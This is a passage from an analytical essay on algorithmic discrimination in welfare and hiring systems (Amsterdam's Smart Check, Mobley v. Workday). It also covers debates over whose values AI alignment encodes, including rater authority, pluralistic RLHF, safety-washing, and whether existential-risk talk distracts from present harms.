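The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. When the city tested its own caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the first model's errors. This doesn't fit the simplest version of a common criticism, that a model trained on past decisions learns the prejudices behind them. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would be a gap of about 3 percentage points, and in groups of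 that size the measured gap typically varies by about 2 points by chance. The city's project manager wanted another year to refine the model. A longer trial might have settled the matter, but it would have harmed the people wrongly investigated during it.

Critics also want the people a system affects to help design it, and Amsterdam tried that. Its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council had influenced the details of the model, but it had no power over whether to build one, and the city went ahead.

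The pilot justified the council's distrust, but cancelling it did not end the discrimination. Amsterdam returned to the caseworkers, whose process was also biased, according to the city's own analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, readily agreed that the old process discriminated too. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

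Building the model led Amsterdam to measure its caseworkers' bias for the first time, and abandoning the model seems to have reduced the pressure to address that bias. This is roughly the reverse of what Selbst and colleagues feared, which was that a "fair" model would end the search for other causes. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, feared that colleagues simply wanted to move on.

The law limited what either approach could do. After the Pulitzer Center published the story, a city spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why the city didn't instead build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a model could use much the same methods, and anyone it wrongly picked would get an unnecessary letter rather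 than an investigation.

Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that the only way to prevent discrimination is to address its deeper causes rather than optimise a model afterwards. The Smart Check case supports her warning about optimisation, but the US health algorithm shows that addressing deeper causes is not the only way to prevent discrimination.

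### Derek Mobley's case against Workday

There is much less public evidence about hiring software. The most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed in February 2023. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Some of the rejections allegedly arrived within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

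The plaintiffs' explanation is similar to the one about biased data. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications. The court has not decided who is right.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact. In May 2025 she conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue together, which has a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California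 Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. The case concerns three features that compare résumés with job postings or bring up past applicants. Each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

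Workday's position awkwardly resembles that of the structural critics, since both stress the context in which software is used. The company says that employers' settings and recruiters' decisions determine who gets a job, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Critics cite context to demand more responsibility from institutions, but a vendor can cite it to argue that a court must examine each job separately, which few rejected applicants could afford.

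Most job applications fail, whichever employer receives them. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. This weakens Workday's argument that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. A useful comparison would be between the success rates of different groups at employers with and without the feature.

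### Language models in use

No published investigation of a language model in real hiring or welfare decisions seems to match the study of the health algorithm. Amnesty International (2026) examined government risk profiling across several countries, including systems for Danish social benefits and French residence permits, but the problem there is again the prediction of who might break a rule. For language models, the strongest evidence still comes from experiments like Törnberg's and the résumé tests.

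The small number of lawsuits over AI in hiring is a poor reason to think language models are harmless in practice. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80 percent of US employers use AI in hiring, and experts who say lawsuits are few partly because applicants don't know that an employer used it.

### Audits, lawsuits and their limits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, which compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require a comparison by age or disability, so the required audit would not test the main claims of the 15,000 people who joined the Workday case. It also does not ban tools with bad results. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers who break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per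 violation per day. However, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

Without such a duty, institutions may never check. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam suspended its system after journalists obtained the model and found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Outside scrutiny worked in that case, but only after a long dispute over access.

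Companies that test their products for bias can sometimes keep the results private. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Law360 reports that the judge ruled Workday need not give its bias-testing data to the plaintiffs, because the data is protected by attorney-client privilege. An applicant's lawyers must therefore try to work out from employers' records what the vendor may already know.

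Disparate-impact law is the closest thing the United States has to a legal remedy for rules like the internship requirement, because a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, had backed Mobley in court, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The order did not repeal the underlying statutes, so Mobley and other private plaintiffs can continue. But rejected applicants usually see only the rejection, whereas a government agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit.

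Since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. The law doesn't settle the vendor's liability, which Judge Lin's California ruling addresses more directly. She held that Workday could be liable under state law for discrimination it allegedly took part in from its headquarters, even when the applicant and the job were elsewhere.

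## Who sets the values and what claims of alignment are used for

An employer that screens applicants with a language model chooses the job criteria, but the model's developer has already decided what counts as a helpful, harmful or fair answer. Structural critics object that a handful of companies make this choice for everyone else. They also object that the word "aligned" helps companies sell products and deflect scrutiny.

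### What 94 papers mean by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers on value alignment take human values to be. Three of its six authors work at Google. The team began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

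Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The questions included whether the paper treated values as preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices, or as principles, such as human rights; whether values could change over time; and whether the paper identified whose values it meant. The table shows the main results and how often a paper's two readers agreed.

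| Treatment of values | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| No definition or description | 79% | 75% |
| Values are measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Training maximises a utility or reward | 87% | 84% |
| No particular group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
| "Thin" account of values | 66% | 53% |
| Values are static | 53% | 51% |

A thin account uses values only to score or rank things, while a thick one describes what a value means in a particular society. Only 3 percent of the papers gave a thick account.

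The 82 percent figure supports the critics' complaint that researchers reduce values to choices between responses. But the sampling made a high figure likely, because three of the four starting papers are about training models on human feedback. Smart and colleagues were not surprised by the 87 percent figure, because RLHF maximises a reward by design.

The finding that 53 percent of papers treat values as static is much less reliable. Two readers agreed on this question only about half the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team puts its overall agreement at about 85 percent, but the fifteen figures it reports average 70 percent. The sample also ends in 2024 and favours papers that had time to collect citations, so it misses newer proposals such as full-stack alignment.

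Some of these researchers would reply that they never set out to define human values. Collin Burns and others wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That defence is reasonable when nearly everyone agrees about the outcome, as with a model that could help make a biological weapon. It is weaker for a model that ranks job applicants, because people disagree about what makes an applicant deserving.

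Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated responses, and the number was usually below 100. Some researchers had replaced people with simulated raters or AI judges because they considered people expensive, slow, or unreliable about their own preferences. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans" and worry that it removes ways for people to contest a model's values.

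### What authority a rater has

Whether the loss of human raters matters depends on the role they played. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Suppose a rater has to judge whether a rejection letter is demeaning. If she acts as an extension of the developer, she should answer as the developer would, and it can overrule her whenever it disagrees. If her answer is evidence, it bears on whether the letter is demeaning, or whether people in her community would find it so, and the developer would be irrational to ignore it. If she has authority, she and her fellow raters help decide what the model may write, even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

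Developers seldom state what role they want raters to play, but their procedures give clues. A company that checks raters against its own "gold standard" answers wants them to extend its judgment. One that asks "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" wants evidence of what most people think. One that begins a prompt with "As a representative of the community" is treating the rater as having authority.

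Coyne suggests that raters can acquire authority only as a group, and probably only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to their having this power. They would then work as a "mini-legislature". OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their skill, so they don't meet the first condition.

One objection is that raters can't have independent authority over a company that hires them and designs their task. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, including some with power to supervise the government itself. The comparison is limited because a statute usually protects such an agency, while a company can disband a panel of raters when it dislikes the result. The panel's authority would be secure only if an outside body enforced its decisions.

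Even when a panel of raters is representative, someone at the company developing the AI has to decide how much weight to give each rater. For example, 100 raters, 10 of whom speak African American English, might judge a chatbot that corrects users' grammar without being asked. If 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 find this insulting, a majority vote approves the corrections by 83 to 17. A developer that wanted evidence about insults to speakers of the dialect would give those 10 raters more weight.

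Raters' working conditions make it even harder for them to have authority. Coyne says one choice developers face is whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers. A paid worker who can lose the job for disagreeing is poorly placed to overrule the employer. Safety researchers give such workers little attention. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that labour conditions feature much more in ethics research than in safety research, and that the abuse of crowdworkers is a recognised risk in ethics research. AI feedback could spare raters from reading disturbing text for low pay, but it would also remove what influence they have.

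### Applicants as principals

Economists typically describe delegation as a *principal*, such as a homeowner, hiring an *agent*, such as a builder, who may have different aims or know things the homeowner doesn't. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by Travis LaCroix of Durham University, applies this framework to AI and identifies three sources of misalignment. A model's objective may be a poor proxy for its principal's goal, the principal may be unable to check what the model does, or several principals may want different things.

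A hiring model could pursue exactly the employer's goal, keep records that the employer can inspect, and still serve the employer in ways that harm applicants. LaCroix therefore thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. Institutions have to keep answering that question, and the people affected need ways to contest the answer.

However, applicants don't fit the economic concept of a principal well. The employer delegated a task to the model, but Lakisha delegated nothing and can't dismiss the model. She has a claim to fair treatment because the decision affects her life, and a theory of delegation doesn't supply the moral or legal argument that claim needs.

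The framework is more helpful about information. Economists call an action "non-verifiable" when nobody can prove it to a third party such as a court, even if those involved can observe it. Rejected applicants are often worse off, since they can't observe how the software scored them.

### Pluralistic alignment and the power to refuse

Many alignment researchers accept that one reward function can't represent everyone. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to accommodate people who disagree. A 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and others, estimates a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ of raters and trains the model $\pi$ to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

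$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose 70 percent of raters give one style of answer a reward of 1 and another style 0.6, while the other 30 percent give the first style 0 and the second 0.8. The first style has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.66, so a developer that maximises the average would choose it. A developer using MaxMin-RLHF would choose the second, because its lowest group reward is 0.6 rather than 0.

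This helps a minority of raters, but a job applicant may not belong to any group whose rewards the developer measured. Personalised models have a similar problem. Sriyash Poddar and others have proposed learning the hidden context behind each user's preferences, but in hiring, the user is the recruiter. A model that adapted to a recruiter's idea of a good colleague might discriminate more.

Other researchers look for a fair procedure that people who disagree can use to choose a model's values. The experiment in which about 1,000 Americans wrote principles for an Anthropic model was one such procedure, and Moral Graph Elicitation is another. LaCroix notes that researchers increasingly borrow from theories of democratic deliberation and from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

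Smart and colleagues doubt that pluralistic methods go far enough, because they think most still treat values as something to measure and maximise. This objection may be true of MaxMin-RLHF, but it is less convincing for a process in which people argue about principles and can change their minds.

A more serious objection is that consultation may not transfer any power. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop age from its welfare model but couldn't stop it from building the model. A developer that consults the public likewise chooses the question, the participants, and whether to use the answer. Consultation can still improve a model, but it transfers power only if the people consulted can make the company act against its wishes, such as by withdrawing a model from use in hiring.

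### Alignment as a selling point

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were early critics of how companies talk about safety. In a 2023 *Science* article, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's present or future dangers.

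Other critics speak of *safety-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. Richard Ren and others used the term in 2024 after finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. People also use the term more loosely for companies that advertise safety work to win customers or avoid regulation. Jessica Dai, whom Smart and colleagues quote, argues that, because of financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise".

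A safety claim can be true even if a company has a commercial motive for making it. InstructGPT, for example, was both a better product than GPT-3 and better at following instructions. Critics who accuse a company of safety-washing need evidence that it claimed more than it had shown, and ideally that a customer relied on the claim instead of checking it.

Euronews reported in October 2024 that the European Parliament would use Anthropic's technology to make more than two million official documents accessible, dating back to 1952. The tool, Archibot, uses Claude to answer questions about the documents. Smart and colleagues write that the Parliament based its choice on Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI, its method of training on written principles, is value-aligned.

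Their source is *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), in which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties quotes documents it obtained from the Parliament. Kris Shrishak, who wrote it, is also one of Smart's co-authors, so the two accounts are not independent. In the documents, officials wrote that the constitutional approach ensures that Claude's answers respect "the values provided by the Declaration of Human Rights". They also cited Claude's training as a safeguard for personal data.

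Anthropic encouraged this kind of confidence. Its case study for prospective customers, *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, lists Constitutional AI among Archibot's features and describes it as "Ensuring trustworthy and controlled use of AI technology". But a training method shows what a developer was aiming for, and the Parliament had to test Archibot to find out whether it gives accurate answers and protects personal data.

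The Parliament did some testing, with thirty questions in French. According to ICCL, Claude named "Robert Schuman 7", probably the address of a café in Brussels, as a first president. ICCL also reports that the Parliament did no data protection impact assessment and didn't evaluate the tool for use by the general public, although anyone can use it.

The documents show that officials relied on the claim of alignment, but not that the claim decided the purchase. The Parliament already used Amazon's cloud through a European Commission contract and had no direct contract with Anthropic. Besides Claude, the Parliament supplied test results only for Amazon's own Titan, which did no better. Its newer internal platform offers models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral alongside Claude, according to TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop*. So the Parliament doesn't seem to require that the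 models it uses be trained with Constitutional AI.

This is a minor example of what critics fear, since a poor answer about parliamentary history rarely causes anyone to lose their job. A public body could do much more damage by accepting the same assurance about a model for checking benefit claims.

### Separate research fields

Critics also worry that alignment takes money and attention away from work on discrimination. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". They describe "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until speculative future risks are dealt with.

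Their data show separation between the safety and ethics fields, but their count of papers can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without safety research. They report that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two groups, and conclude that the links are fragile. Yet when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of the concentration has little to do with the divide.

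Distance in the co-authorship network is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random.

To study what papers discuss rather than who writes them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 percent as "disengaged". Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side with little engagement, 59 made a serious attempt to connect them, and 32 confronted the other field.

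The word "disengaged" can mislead because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers that had no reason to raise the subject. Someone who writes about defending a model against hackers isn't necessarily avoiding a debate about racism. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' agreement with the language model was only moderate at first and improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

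The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About three in ten of the papers that connected or confronted the fields discussed moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Some applied safety methods such as reward models to the question of whose values a system should follow, while others expressed doubt that anyone could combine contested values into a single target.

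Papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than papers that did not, but offered methods for reducing unfairness less often. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the differences are real, researchers who engage with the other field tend to name discrimination as a risk but leave it to others to propose remedies.

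### Public concern, money and law

The existence of two separate fields is not enough to show that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks one version of the distraction argument into causal steps. Talk of existential risk would have to increase hype and investment, which would then draw effort away from present harms. The release of ChatGPT may instead have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

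The effect on public opinion is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

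The stories about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought these harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found a small, statistically insignificant increase.

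Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Their main questions also allowed people to rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature or a charity has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

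News coverage doesn't seem to have abandoned present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasise tangible effects on society more than researchers do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, several of whom work for advocacy organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), reports that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

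Existential risk has attracted money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the British government's 2023 summit, the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received, and SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. Smart and colleagues also mention a £15 million British fund for alignment research.

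None of this money has been shown to have been diverted from work on discrimination. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, or kept the money. In November 2023, when existential risk was prominent in the news, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order the month before covered bias as well as catastrophic risks.

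President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement is the clearest recent setback for discrimination law in the United States. It applied whether or not a decision involved AI, so worries about superintelligence probably had little to do with it. Some states have meanwhile kept making rules about present harms, including Connecticut's rules on AI in discrimination claims.

Displacement would be easier to establish inside a company, where one management sets both budgets, so the cuts Lazar and Nelson described are more relevant than the size of any donation. A company that dismissed its trust and safety staff while hiring alignment researchers might have chosen one kind of work over the other, or it might have cut those jobs anyway to save money. Only its internal budgets could show which.
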